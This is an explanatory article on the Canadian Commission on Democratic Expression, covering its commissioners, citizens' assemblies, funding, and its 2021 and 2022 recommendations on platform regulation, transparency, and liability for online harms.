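# The Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression: members, mandate and reports

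## What was the commission, who sat on it and how did it work?

The Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression was an advisory panel that studied harmful speech on the internet and recommended what Canada should do about it. The Public Policy Forum (PPF), a think tank in Ottawa, set it up in spring 2020 for a three-year term and picked its members. The commission was not a public inquiry, and its members had no power to summon witnesses, demand documents from companies or bind governments. They could only offer what PPF's *Announcing the findings from the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression* (2021) called "informed advice".

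The commission's members and topic changed from year to year. In 2020–21, seven commissioners produced a six-part plan for regulating platforms (companies, such as social media services and search engines, that spread content made by their users). In 2021–22, nine commissioners studied transparency. Each year PPF also convened a Citizens' Assembly, a group of Canadians chosen by lottery who studied related questions and made their own recommendations.

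### Origins

The Public Policy Forum (PPF) was founded in 1987 to get civil servants and business leaders talking to each other, according to its *About PPF* page. Its work on social media grew out of *The Shattered Mirror*, a study of the news industry it published in January 2017. A Canadian House of Commons committee later credited that study with confirming that advertising money was moving from news outlets to digital companies, notably Google and Facebook. Edward Greenspon, a former journalist, was PPF's president at the time. In his foreword to the commission's first report, *Harms Reduction* (2021), by Anderson, Caron-Malenfant and colleagues, he recalls asking a Facebook executive during the research why the site was full of false claims about Barack Obama's birthplace. The executive replied that many people believed the claims and that it wasn't Facebook's place to decide who was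 right.

The Digital Democracy Project, a joint venture with McGill University in Montreal, followed in autumn 2018. Its staff briefed journalists on disinformation (false information spread deliberately) and then tracked it through the 2019 federal election. The Public Policy Forum's *Digital Democracy Project* page identifies the project's third phase, which covered policy, as the separately named commission.

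Greenspon wanted a contemporary version of the Special Committee on Hate Propaganda, usually called the Cohen Committee after its chair, the McGill law dean Maxwell Cohen. That committee reported in 1966, and its work led directly to the hate propaganda offences in Canada's Criminal Code. One of its original members, a law professor named Pierre Trudeau, told a 1965 meeting that he had at first thought the problem too small to justify new laws, but had come to think that its effect on the people insulted mattered more than its size. Trudeau left to run for office and, as prime minister, saw the committee's recommendations through. PPF's panel had no such route into power. Its subject was also harder to define, since Cohen's committee dealt with people who spread hatred, while the new one also had to deal with the companies that carry and amplify what such people write.

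### The mandate and the Charter

The initiative ran from April 2020 to March 2023, with a new topic planned for each year. For the first, PPF asked how to reduce harmful speech on the internet without impairing free speech. The commissioners' formal mandate was to find an answer to hateful and harmful material online while protecting the public's access to "reliably sourced information". They began with hate speech but soon decided that they could not separate it from related harms. They used "online harms" as an umbrella term for hate speech, harassment, threats, disinformation and other material, some of it criminal and some lawful.

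That widening matters because any law on speech has to satisfy the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution. Section 2(b) protects freedom of thought, belief, opinion and expression, including freedom of the press. Section 1 allows only reasonable limits on Charter rights, which must be set out in law and "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The state bears the burden of proving this to an independent court.

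Tobacco advertising is an example of how this works. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertisements, along with a rule requiring health warnings that did not name their source. Parliament then passed narrower rules against lifestyle advertising, advertising that appeals to the young and misleading claims, and required warnings that named their source. The court upheld these rules in 2007. Judges have also accepted limits on political advertising, on pornography and, in *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), on hate speech. Anderson and colleagues describe their position as stronger on free speech than that of some other jurisdictions, and say they dislike broad takedown rules. They add that people driven offline by harassment have also lost their freedom of expression, and conclude that not all Charter values support leaving platforms alone.

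### The commissioners

Beverley McLachlin, Chief Justice of Canada from 2000 to 2017 and the first woman in the post, was the best known of the first seven members. Her record as a judge made it hard to accuse the panel of being careless about speech. Before becoming Chief Justice, she dissented in *Keegstra*, voting to strike down the hate propaganda offence that the majority upheld. Two years later, in *R. v. Zundel*, she wrote the majority judgment that struck down the old offence of spreading false news.

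Two other members were lawyers. Adam Dodek was dean of common law at the University of Ottawa and had been chief of staff to Ontario's attorney general. Jameel Jaffer, who grew up in Kingston and Toronto, ran the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which goes to court to defend freedom of speech and the press. He had earlier been deputy legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union and had once clerked for McLachlin, as Carolino (2020) notes in *New commission exploring impact of digital media on democracy includes McLachlin, Dodek*. He signed the commission's first report with a separate statement of reservations.

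The remaining four came from politics, public participation, advocacy and broadcasting:

- Rick Anderson, a political strategist and principal at Earnscliffe Strategy, had advised prime ministers and party leaders.
- Julie Caron-Malenfant headed the Institut du Nouveau Monde, a non-partisan institute that promotes citizen participation.
- Amira Elghawaby, a journalist and human rights advocate, had spent five years at the National Council of Canadian Muslims and was a founding board member of the Canadian Anti-Hate Network.
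- Jean La Rose had been chief executive of the Aboriginal Peoples Television Network from 2002 to 2019.

McLachlin, Anderson and Elghawaby stayed for the second year, and the other four left. The Public Policy Forum's *Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression* page lists six newcomers: Wendy Chun, who held a research chair in new media at Simon Fraser University; Nathalie Des Rosiers, a law professor and principal of Massey College in Toronto; Merelda Fiddler-Potter, a doctoral candidate in public policy; Philip N. Howard, professor of internet studies at Oxford; Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Ottawa; and Taylor Owen of McGill. All six worked at universities, whereas the first panel had been mostly practitioners. The change made sense for a year about how platforms work internally and what outsiders should be able to see.

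### Hearings and research

The first panel met by video. After a planning meeting on May 13, 2020, it held 13 sessions with witnesses between June 22 and December 10, then met four times to deliberate, the last time on January 7, 2021. The commissioners call this nine months of study. Seventeen people testified, a few of them more than once.

Some witnesses described how little existing law helps. Mohamad Fakih, who owns a restaurant chain, had won a defamation suit against people who ran an online hate campaign against him, at a cost most Canadians could not bear. Two detectives from the Toronto police hate crime unit explained that encrypted messaging and identity-masking tools can leave them with little evidence to collect, even with a warrant. Ben Scott, the director of the advocacy group Reset, urged the panel to start with the companies that supply the content and turn to educating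 audiences later, saying that "regulation is easier than education."

Kevin Chan of Facebook and Michele Austin of Twitter appeared at the same session on August 20. The commissioners also received 14 written submissions between September and the end of November, 11 from organizations and three from individuals. The organizations included Facebook, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, B'nai Brith Canada and the Canadian Anti-Hate Network, where Elghawaby had been a founding board member. The report's figure of "more than 30 individuals and organizations" evidently combines the 17 witnesses and the 14 submissions. This is a fair amount of evidence for a panel without staff lawyers or powers of compulsion, though much less than a public inquiry would collect.

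The commissioners also had papers written for them. McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy ran the research program, and the first report lists eight papers, one of them still untitled, on subjects that include hate speech law, pandemic disinformation and the options for a regulator. Six of the 17 witnesses wrote or co-wrote papers on the list, and a seventh, Owen, headed the centre.

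In the first year, Owen was the commission's research adviser and also testified twice. He argued that online harms grow out of the platforms' commercial needs to reach enormous scale, keep users online to see more advertisements, gather personal data, and tune their algorithms accordingly. The commissioners adopted this view and closed their report by calling for more work on root causes. McGill University's *Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression* page gives the second year's central question as how to address "the root causes of disinformation and other harms", while PPF's version concerns transparency and accountability instead. By then Owen was co-chair with McLachlin, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Announcing the Second Year of the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression*, and his centre was still running the research.

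PPF and McGill both called the research program independent. At the launch, Michel Cormier, the commission's executive director, described research "not overseen by technology providers or a study's sponsoring party" (Public Policy Forum, 2020). Nothing on the public record contradicts this claim of independence from platforms and funders, but the research was not independent of the commission. In the second year, one person helped lead both the panel that weighed the evidence and the centre that organized it. This overlap was not secret, and Canada has few experts on platform regulation. Still, agreement between a commissioned paper and a commission report amounts to roughly one opinion.

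### The first Citizens' Assembly

The Citizens' Assembly was meant to resemble the country's population in a way that a commission of seven eminent people could not. MASS LBP, a Canadian organization that designs citizens' assemblies, ran it, and Peter MacLeod chaired it. MASS LBP selected the members by civic lottery. It mailed invitations to 12,500 randomly selected households and drew 42 members from those willing to serve, so that the group would broadly match the population.

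Anderson and colleagues put the number of positive replies at 369. PPF gave the number as more than 450 in its launch release and more than 400 in its January 2021 announcement, and does not explain the difference. On any of these figures, only 3 or 4 percent of households said yes. The draw selected 21 women and 21 men from every province and territory, including 11 members from Ontario and nine from Quebec. Nine were French speakers, three identified as Indigenous and eight as members of a visible minority. A lottery like this can correct for age or province, but not for whatever led so few households to answer a letter about social media and democracy.

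The Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression invited people to a citizens' assembly on digital technology, with paid travel to meetings in Ottawa in May 2020 and Winnipeg in June. The pandemic arrived while the invitations were in the mail, so the assembly met entirely online, in 18 sessions on evenings and weekends from September to mid-December. Three people withdrew when the dates changed. Each member put in 43 hours, according to the Public Policy Forum (PPF) report *Canadian Citizens’ Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2021). The published total of 1,677 hours is exactly 39 times 43, so it seems that 39 people did the work, although PPF continued to refer to 42.

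Assembly members heard from more than a dozen experts and from senior representatives of Google and Facebook. The members met the commissioners on November 21 and presented their conclusions on December 12, five days before the commissioners began their final deliberations. They unanimously endorsed 33 recommendations, including the creation of a new regulator for platforms, though the report's appendix contains minority reports. Two more assemblies followed, in 2021 and 2022.

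PPF announced the two reports together under a headline that began "Public opinion and experts agree". That is fair as a description of the experts, but it stretches the evidence on public opinion, because a few dozen volunteers who have spent 43 hours on a subject with expert guidance no longer think what the public thinks. An assembly is meant to show what ordinary people may conclude once they have studied a question. For public opinion in the usual sense, the commissioners had a 2019 poll of 3,000 Canadians, which showed more divided views. Asked who was most responsible for dealing with disinformation, hate speech and extreme views on platforms, 35 percent chose the companies and 31 percent chose users.

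### Who paid

The Government of Canada and the McConnell Foundation funded the commission, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression* page. The federal share came through Canadian Heritage, the department responsible for culture and media. Canadian Heritage's *Ongoing Support for Research and Media Literacy Projects* (2021) gives that share as $2.5 million over four years. This covered the whole Digital Democracy Project, of which the commission was one phase, so the commission's part must have been smaller.

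Canadian Heritage's *Digital Citizen Initiative* page lists its support for the project under a research program meant to build evidence for future policy-making. The department also gave $325,000 to a PPF fellowship program for 2021 to 2024, and the federal employment department held a PPF membership in 2021. Such ties are ordinary for a Canadian think tank, but they mean that when the commission told Ottawa to take a more active role online, the advice came from an organization that received federal money, including for this project.

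PPF's members also include companies. The Public Policy Forum (2022) counted more than 200 member organizations from across sectors at the time of the commission. It is unconfirmed whether Facebook, Google or Twitter was a member between 2020 and 2022, and no platform is among the commission's named funders. Dues alone would not have given a company much influence. At the rates on the Public Policy Forum's *Membership* page, a company with revenue above $500 million pays $20,000 a year, so three years of dues would equal a little over 2 percent of the federal grant. PPF also accepts sponsorships and program partnerships, which have no fixed price.

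## How would the 2021 report's duty and regulator have worked?

In its 2021 report, the commission recommended a law requiring platforms to take reasonable steps against harm, and a regulator to enforce it. The regulator would have dealt mainly with how platforms run, including what their algorithms promote and how they handle repeat abusers. Most complaints about individual posts would have gone to a separate online tribunal.

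### The diagnosis and its evidence

Anderson and colleagues argue that platforms cause much of the harm themselves, because they choose what to show and to whom. In their view, a false story goes viral because an algorithm amplified it, and a mob attacks a journalist because the platform made one person's attack visible to everyone else. The commissioners call platforms "the editorial directors of the digital public sphere" and reject the comparison with a phone company, which carries calls without choosing among them. But they accept that no platform can vet every post in advance, the way a newspaper would.

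Their best example is Facebook, which changed its news feed after the US election of November 2020 to favour established outlets such as the New York Times and National Public Radio. A month later, during the Senate runoffs in Georgia, it changed the feed back and partisan sites regained their prominence. Neither change required deleting posts, so a law concerned only with illegal posts would not have applied.

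The rest of the evidence supports the claim that Canadians meet abuse online better than the claim that amplification causes it. Police-reported cybercrime rose from 17,887 incidents in 2015 to 44,136 in 2019, or about 25 percent a year, which the commissioners treat as a sign that hate speech and other harms are growing. But 21,047 of the 2019 incidents (48 percent) were fraud, while 9,770 (22 percent) were threats, criminal harassment, or indecent or harassing communications. The commissioners' list of common offences does not include hate propaganda.

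Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase. According to the notes on the official indicator *Incidence of cyber-crime*, counts from before 2020 are too low because some police services could not report cybercrime in every year. The 2019 figures in Statistics Canada's *Police-reported data on cybercrime, hate crime and organized crime, 2019* (2020) cover only some police services. Police data also miss incidents that victims don't report to police. Canadians told Statistics Canada of 223,000 hate-motivated incidents in 2019, according to CTV News' *Police investigated fewer than 1 per cent of hate crimes Canadians experienced*, while police recorded 1,946 hate crimes. Online abuse may therefore be far more common than the police figures suggest, and those figures don't reliably show how fast it grew.

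The commissioners also relied on Abacus Data's 2019 poll of 3,000 Canadians for Ryerson University's Leadership Lab. Six in ten respondents wanted the government to make social media companies fix the problems they had created, and 63 percent put reducing hate speech, harassment and disinformation ahead of protecting free speech. Only 28 percent trusted platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, according to The Pointer's *Ryerson study shows only 28 percent of Canadians trust social media* (2019).

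Other results from the same poll were less helpful to the commission's case. Roth (2019) reported in *Social media giants among least-trusted companies, says Ryerson Leadership Lab research* that respondents still trusted the companies more than the government to deal with disinformation and hate speech. Support for new rules also fell if platforms would start charging a fee or shut down as a result. The commissioners mention neither finding. Demand for government intervention kept growing, however, and reached 71 percent in 2021, according to The Dais, the think tank that continued the surveys. But polls mostly measure worry. About half of those who got their news from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube said they saw hate speech at least weekly, using their own definitions of hate speech.

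The Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the commissioners that there was still too little evidence about the extent and impact of the problem. This seems too strict for threats and harassment, since thousands of police-recorded cases a year are reason enough to act. The association had a point about the claim on amplification. The platforms own the data that could test that claim, which is a good argument for forcing them to share it but a weaker one for imposing a broad duty at the same time.

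### The duty to act responsibly

Parliament would have put the duty into statute. The duty would have covered social media companies, large messaging groups, search engines and other operators that spread content made by users or third parties. People and sites that publish only their own material would have been exempt.

A platform would have had to show that it was taking reasonable measures to prevent harm to individuals and groups, and that it adjusted them when necessary. The commissioners did not expect harm to disappear, so a platform could have carried an abusive post and still complied. They compared this with environmental law, where courts let a company defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care, for example by training its staff properly. A platform's risk of liability would have grown if it amplified harmful content, ignored requests to remove it or let the same person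 offend repeatedly.

The commissioners did not want the duty to create a new tort, so someone hurt by a post could not have sued the platform for breaching it. The regulator would have enforced the duty instead. Article 19.17 of the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico also limits platforms' civil liability for what their users post. The commissioners found the article's effect on Canadian law unclear and asked the government to publish an independent legal opinion within six months.

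The duty's name is still in use. Geist (2026), in *Archive for August, 2026*, refers to a legislated duty to act responsibly in Bill C-34.

### The regulator and the Social Media Council

The regulator would have operated at arm's length from the government of the day, and companies could have sought review of its decisions. Its main job would have been to publish and enforce a code of conduct that spelled out what the duty required. It would also have published regular evaluations of each platform's performance.

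The British government was then proposing a similar duty of care. The commissioners saw this approach's focus on systems as a major advantage, because a regulator that had to rule on thousands of posts would have no time left to address the causes of harm and would constantly have to weigh alleged harm against free speech.

Fines would have depended on how serious and frequent the violations were, and on the size and reach of the company. The commissioners named no maximum, but they wanted powers similar to those being discussed abroad. Britain's plan included fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. It also included the power to block services and left open a later law to jail executives. The European Union was proposing fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue for large platforms. Smaller fines would have had little effect on a company like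 Google's parent, which ended 2020 with a market value of US$1.2 trillion. Start-ups would have faced lighter demands, but the regulator would still have overseen small platforms that promoted extreme speech.

A Social Media Council, attached to the regulator, would have brought platforms, civil society groups and ordinary citizens together to advise on the code, with the regulator making the final decisions. The commissioners hoped that an open forum would make it harder for rich companies to capture the regulator in private. But it would also have given those companies a permanent role in advising on the rules, so the council's balance would have depended largely on who chose the other members and whether those members had enough staff to keep up with the companies. The commissioners' plan included professional support for the council but did not settle how its members would be appointed.

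### What platforms would have had to disclose

A regulator cannot judge whether a company's measures are reasonable without knowing what they are. The commissioners therefore wanted platforms to file regular risk assessment reports, which the regulator would publish with its own analysis. Each report would have set out:

- changes to the terms of service, and the number and type of removals, account cancellations and complaints;
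- how many moderators the company had, where they worked, how it trained them and what guidelines they applied to Canadian content;
- how its algorithms identified problem content;
- what it was doing about wider risks, such as those to public health and elections.

The regulator could also have compelled a platform to hand over other information, and could have conducted independent audits of its algorithms. An audit might have checked, for instance, whether the platform used its ranking system to limit the spread of the most serious harms. Where necessary, the regulator could have required companies to share data with researchers and journalists.

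The commissioners were also concerned about online advertising, because an advertiser can aim a message at a dozen people and run tens of thousands of versions of it. Canada already required a registry of election advertisements, but the commissioners wanted a public archive of all advertisements at all times, showing whom each one targeted and how many people it reached. They also wanted platforms to label bots (automated accounts) by default and to notify people who had dealt with an account that later turned out to be automated. They did not propose banning bots, because some are useful, such as those that track edits to politicians' Wikipedia pages. Sites would also have had to disclose who ultimately owned or controlled them.

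These are the most concrete proposals in the plan. They are also the easiest to defend, because they would have restricted very little speech and produced the evidence that the civil liberties association found lacking.

### What would have happened to one abusive post?

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous account posts a photograph of a pharmacist at work, with an insult about her religion and a suggestion that people tell her what they think of her. The platform's algorithm shows the post to 200,000 users, and people start calling her.

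The pharmacist would normally have begun by complaining to the platform. If that failed, she could have used notice and notice, a procedure from Canadian copyright law. She would explain her complaint, and the platform would have to forward it to the person behind the account, keeping both identities confidential. That person would then have a limited time to withdraw the post, but would not have to reply. A platform that failed to pass on the notice would be liable. The commissioners hoped this would resolve many disputes that start in the heat of the moment. It would probably do little to stop someone who enjoys the pharmacist's distress.

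She could also have gone to the e-tribunal, with or without sending a notice first. The model was British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, condominium disputes and some motor vehicle cases online. It guides the parties through negotiation and facilitation before anyone imposes a decision. The federal version could have mediated, ordered the poster to stop or issued fines.

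Several groups had instead asked the commissioners to bring back section 13 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, a former provision on hate speech. The commissioners hesitated because online hate cases had drained the Canadian Human Rights Commission's resources and exposed its staff to threats. They also feared that reviving the section would turn platform regulation into a partisan fight.

Suppose the poster adds the pharmacist's home address and says he is coming for her. The regulator would generally have left single posts alone, but it could have ordered the platform to remove this one within 24 hours if the threat to her safety was credible and imminent. The tribunal or a court could later have decided whether to restore the post. If he says he is coming tonight, a 24-hour deadline is too long and she needs the police.

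If the platform had deleted the post and closed the account, the poster could also have challenged that decision at the tribunal. The regulator would have used the tribunal's record of cases to judge the platform as a whole. It might have asked why the algorithm sent an insult to 200,000 people, or how many earlier complaints the company had received about the account. A pattern of neglect could have led to a fine.

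The original post, made before any threat, is the difficult case because it is cruel but may well be legal. The commissioners say their report concerns illegal speech and, in particular, offensive speech that no law restricts, but they do not explain what rule the tribunal would have applied to lawful speech. The code of conduct would have bound platforms, while the pharmacist's dispute is partly with a person.

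### Why not a takedown law?

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, offered a simpler model. Such laws list forbidden categories of content, give platforms a fixed period such as 24 hours to remove it, and carry heavy penalties. The commissioners disliked the incentives this creates. Platforms risk a fine for leaving up a forbidden post but usually risk nothing for deleting a lawful one, so a cautious company deletes whatever looks doubtful. Doubtful cases are common, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association warned in testimony to a House of Commons committee, available on openparliament.ca, that "the precise contours of hate speech are not easily discerned".

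The commissioners admit that evidence of over-removal was scarce. They point out that the available data came from the companies and would miss cases where a platform had already tightened its terms of service as a precaution. That is plausible, but their case against NetzDG still rests more on a prediction about incentives than on results from Germany.

The commissioners chose an approach that would restrict speech less than a takedown law, though such a law would have had support. In the 2019 poll, three in four respondents wanted platforms to remove illegal content promptly. The Citizens' Assembly, whose report the Public Policy Forum published, urged Ottawa to impose significant financial penalties on platforms that were slow to remove hateful content.

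The commissioners' plan still carried some of NetzDG's risk of excessive removal. NetzDG dealt with content that was already illegal, whereas the Canadian duty would also have covered lawful speech. A company facing a huge fine for doing too little about "harm" has good reason to delete more. The plan's safeguards would have helped, because diligent companies would have had a defence, a single mistake would have mattered less than a pattern, and users could have challenged removals. For any one disputed post, these safeguards offered better protection than a 24-hour deadline. They would have offered less protection against a platform banning a whole category of lawful argument. The risk reports would have revealed such a ban, but the regulator would have had little ground for opposing it beyond a general instruction to respect free speech.

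### Anonymity

The commissioners found no question harder than whether people should be able to post anonymously. Police and anti-hate activists told them that anonymity emboldens offenders. But whistleblowers, victims of domestic abuse and dissidents threatened by foreign agents in Canada may need anonymity to stay safe. People who post under their real names, including politicians, also spread plenty of hate.

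The Citizens' Assembly concluded that "anonymity is not a right" and that nobody should be able to use it to escape the consequences of harmful, hateful or defamatory speech. Under its "double-blind" scheme, the regulator would hold a second key to each anonymous account and could use it only with a court order or warrant in a criminal investigation. Jerard San Juan, an assembly member who had wanted a right to true anonymity, wrote in a minority report that he had proposed the scheme as a compromise.

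The commissioners put privacy and the protection of dissent first, but allowed exceptions for criminal investigations and serial offenders. The regulator could have named serial offenders publicly, subject to a court challenge.

The two positions are closer than they look, but the commission's is harsher in one respect, because it would have let a regulator expose someone who had committed no crime. The assembly's key would not have allowed that. However, the assembly's scheme would have made every anonymous user traceable in advance, including whistleblowers who never harm anyone. A leak or a hostile government could then expose the people who most need protection. On balance the commissioners made the better choice, though they do not say how the regulator would identify a serial offender who had given the platform a false name.

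### Jaffer's reservations and the problem of scale

Jameel Jaffer agreed that Canada needed a new regulatory framework and praised the transparency proposals. But in a concurring statement he declined to fully endorse the duty, because his colleagues had left its content almost entirely to Parliament and the regulator. He wanted to know which categories of harmful speech would trigger it. He also wanted at least a rough account of how lawmakers would weigh free speech against privacy, equality and due process, and choose between competing ideas of free speech.

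The commissioners reply that they left the standards vague on purpose. They say technology moves so fast that any rules written in 2021 would need adjusting within one to three years, and that the government, the regulator and the council could fill in the code over time. That is a fair answer about details such as audit methods, but it doesn't address Jaffer's objection, which was about scope. The commissioners' own list of harms runs from incitement to violence to conspiracy theories and phony consumer reviews, and new technology will not settle which of these the law should cover. Much of the list has no settled definition, although the courts have defined hate, as the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the BC Civil Liberties Association and the Centre for Free Expression argued in their *Joint Submission Regarding Proposed Legal Remedies to Combat Online Hate* (2020).

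In *Social media responsibility and free speech*, von Finckenstein and Menzies (2022), former chair and vice-chair of the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, proposed a more specific plan. Their law would have had a similar structure, including duties of care, a council and an approved code of conduct. It would have applied to large social media companies, singled out the worst content and made the companies responsible for promoting Charter freedoms. Those choices are open to disagreement, but they are the kind Jaffer was asking for.

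Jaffer also doubted the need for a tribunal with a broad mandate. He suggested that the law could require large platforms to offer faster, more transparent appeals at their own expense. Heidi Tworek, a University of British Columbia professor who advised the commission, had argued that a tribunal would move power from opaque company processes to a public body that follows due process and precedent. The commissioners add that Facebook's Oversight Board heard only a handful of cases from around the world and had no Canadian member. The Dais' *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2025* (2025) found that most users consider the platforms' tools for managing online risks ineffective.

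The commissioners' argument is stronger for posts that may be illegal, because a company should not make the final decision on whether someone broke Canadian law. Jaffer's alternative makes more sense for lawful posts, because a platform can apply its own terms of service, while the tribunal would have had no stated rule to apply.

According to Troy Media's *Canada's long march to deny free expression*, Facebook and Twitter deal with millions of complaints a day, and neither McLachlin nor Steven Guilbeault, then the heritage minister, had shown any grasp of the size of the task. This criticism does not apply to the regulator, because the commissioners kept it away from individual posts due to the volume of complaints and left platforms to handle them first.

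The volume of complaints is a stronger criticism of the tribunal. If Canadians made 1 percent of a million daily complaints, and one in a hundred of those went to the tribunal, it would receive 100 new cases every day. The commissioners ask for resources to match the challenge but estimate neither the caseload nor the cost. British Columbia's experience is only a partial guide, because a condominium dispute usually involves settled law and two identified parties.

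## What did the later reports add on transparency and disinformation?

The commission's second report dealt with how platforms choose what people see. The commissioners wanted to let outsiders study those choices and let courts hold companies liable for some of them. They proposed a code on disinformation, negotiated with the platforms, while the second Citizens' Assembly wanted criminal penalties for organized disinformation campaigns.

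### From posts to the systems that rank them

*How to Make Online Platforms More Transparent and Accountable to Canadian Users* (Anderson, Chun and colleagues, 2022) divides a platform into inputs, a closed box and outputs. The inputs are posts, advertisements and personal data, including what the company infers about a user's beliefs. The closed box is the automated system that sorts this material and determines what each user gets. The outputs are what each user sees or doesn't see. In the earlier example of the pharmacist, the insult and the data on other users are inputs, the ranking happens in the closed box, and the post's appearance in 200,000 feeds is the output.

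Criminal, competition and privacy law already apply to platforms' inputs and outputs, at least on paper. The commissioners focused on platforms' internal workings because these had the least outside oversight. They describe their 2021 report as largely about outputs, but it already included algorithm audits and data access for researchers. The 2022 report mostly adds detail on how such measures would work, and it changes the commission's position on lawsuits.

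The panel met 15 times between September 2021 and February 2022 and heard at least 30 witnesses, including the federal privacy commissioner, the chief electoral officer and representatives of Facebook and Google. The commissioners point to the protesters who occupied downtown Ottawa for more than three weeks in February 2022, and to the role of social media in spreading false claims about vaccines. They do not measure how much the platforms' ranking systems contributed to the occupation or to the spread of those claims, so their case for transparency is stronger than their account of how the platforms work.

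Their 13 recommendations come under three themes:

- Transparency: create a gatekeeper to enforce access to platform data, divide that access into three tiers, archive every digital advertisement, and protect whistleblowers.
- Accountability: create the new regulator and strengthen existing ones, scale obligations to the platform and its users' ages, pass a law on platforms' liability for users' posts, require impact assessments and audits of algorithms, and develop a Code of Practice on Disinformation.
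- Empowerment: support Indigenous control of Indigenous data, expand civic education and digital literacy, make it easier to switch platforms, and modernize privacy law.

The recommendation on switching platforms could change the market most. Data portability would let users move their personal data directly to a competitor. Interoperability would let services exchange information, so someone could leave a platform without losing touch with friends who stayed. The commissioners admit that this creates new privacy and security risks, but they expect a net gain if engineers design the connections well.

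### Who would have seen the data?

| Tier | Who | What they could get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | The data a platform uses to choose content and advertisements for that person; data on widely seen public posts and accounts with very large followings | Users apply to the platform for their own data |
| 2 | Researchers, journalists and civil society groups | Data needed for a specific project, such as a study of how harm spreads | Vetting, plus ethical, security and privacy rules |
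| 3 | A small number of specialized public-interest researchers | More detailed data that could affect people's privacy | Stricter versions of the same rules |

In the second tier, the law would have set the broad purposes, and researchers would have decided which data they needed. This matters because a company that chooses the data can steer a study away from the company's worst problems. The commissioners give no examples of data for the third tier, so the gatekeeper would have had to decide which data belonged there.

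The gatekeeper would have approved requests and could have penalized uncooperative platforms and careless researchers. Anderson and colleagues suggest it might operate under the Tri-Council, the three federal agencies that fund health, science and social science research. These agencies know how to judge research proposals, but enforcing orders against multinational companies requires different skills. They are also an odd choice to handle requests from journalists, who would have needed a federal body's approval to investigate companies that the government lobbies and regulates. The proposed advisory board had seats for industry and academics but none for reporters.

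The plan addressed a real need, although most of the commissioners were academics and their own profession stood to gain from it. The commissioners heard that platforms repeatedly refused researchers and journalists access even to public content. A law would at least have stopped access from depending on a company's goodwill.

### Advertising and whistleblowers

The 2021 report had already asked for a public archive of all advertisements. The 2022 version specifies what each entry would contain:

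- who paid, the budget and the total spent;
- the intended and actual reach;
- the categories and other criteria used to target people;
- any voluntary codes of conduct the advertiser follows.

Platforms would have filed all this in one machine-readable format in a single central archive. A researcher could then have followed one advertiser across several platforms without learning a different system for each. The commissioners say in one place that the public could use the archive and in another that access would follow the three tiers. Under the tiers, detailed targeting data might have been available only to approved researchers.

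Some experts urged the commissioners to ban micro-targeting, the use of personal data to aim messages at narrow groups. The commissioners preferred to let the federal privacy commissioner decide how to regulate it. They thought it more useful to know who saw an advertisement than which categories the advertiser had selected. This makes sense because an advertiser can select an innocent-looking interest that happens to pick out a religious or ethnic group.

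The commissioners also wanted whistleblowers to have guarantees against legal, economic and reputational retaliation, because an archive cannot show what managers knew. They found only two Canadian programs that protected private-sector informants, one for offshore tax evasion and one run by Ontario's securities regulator. They did not say which office would receive whistleblowers' reports or whether informants could earn rewards, as some do in the United States.

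### Checking the algorithms

As in the 2021 plan, small platforms would have faced lighter demands but would not have been exempt from the duty. The commissioners added that obligations should also depend on the type of service, and that identical rules would strengthen the largest companies, which can afford big compliance departments.

Services that minors use would have faced stricter rules. In one passage the commissioners ask platforms to keep children's data to a minimum, and in another they say platforms should not collect or retain it at all. A complete ban would be hard to apply, since a platform needs some information about a user's age to know whether the ban applies.

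The commissioners proposed two kinds of checks before a company launches a system. A human rights impact assessment would test whether a product might violate rights such as privacy or freedom from discrimination. An algorithmic impact assessment would cover technical risks, such as bias, and would be repeated as the system changed. In high-risk cases, the checks might show that nobody should build the system. Canada already had a version of this for federal departments, which must complete a questionnaire before they use an automated system to make decisions.

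Audits would then have checked what the system actually did. A company can audit itself or hire an auditor, but the commissioners trusted independent auditors more, who do not need the company's permission. These auditors still need the company's data, so the access rules come first.

Even with access, an auditor may not be able to explain why a complex model made a particular choice. The commissioners considered the most promising approach to be counterfactual explanations, which show how the inputs would have to change to produce a different result. A user might learn, for example, that a conspiracy video would not have appeared if she had left a certain group or watched fewer health videos. But the list of possible changes can be long, and it does not identify which factor was decisive or whether it was biased. The commissioners recommended more research.

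### A route to court

The largest change was to allow some lawsuits against platforms. The 2021 plan would not have let people sue a platform for breaching its duty. The 2022 report would have let courts hear such claims when they concerned how a platform's algorithms selected and amplified certain kinds of content. Courts could have imposed financial penalties or ordered a company to act more responsibly. The commissioners do not explain why they made this change.

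They also called for a general law on intermediary liability, the rules on when a platform is legally responsible for what its users post. Canada had such rules for copyright, but Anderson and colleagues say it was the only G7 country without a law for other content. The few relevant court decisions had given platforms little protection. The proposed law would have shielded companies from some claims over users' posts while leaving users responsible for what they wrote.

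This protection had to be consistent with Article 19.17 of the North American trade agreement, known in Canada as CUSMA. Under that article, a country may not treat a platform as the author of users' posts when deciding who is liable for harm, unless the platform helped create or develop them. The commissioners therefore separated the post from the platform's decision to promote it. The pharmacist could have sued the poster for the insult and the platform for promoting it to 200,000 people. A platform would probably answer that every feed has to rank posts somehow, and that a suit over ranking is in effect a suit over the posts' content. The article's wording does not clearly settle that argument, so the first major case would have tested it.

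Parliament could also have added a safe harbour that let a company ask a judge to strike out a lawsuit by showing that it had tried in good faith to meet its duty. Taking part in impact assessments or cooperating with researchers would have counted as evidence of good faith. The safe harbour would have rewarded companies for being more transparent, but a judge might also have ended a strong claim early because the company had good procedures.

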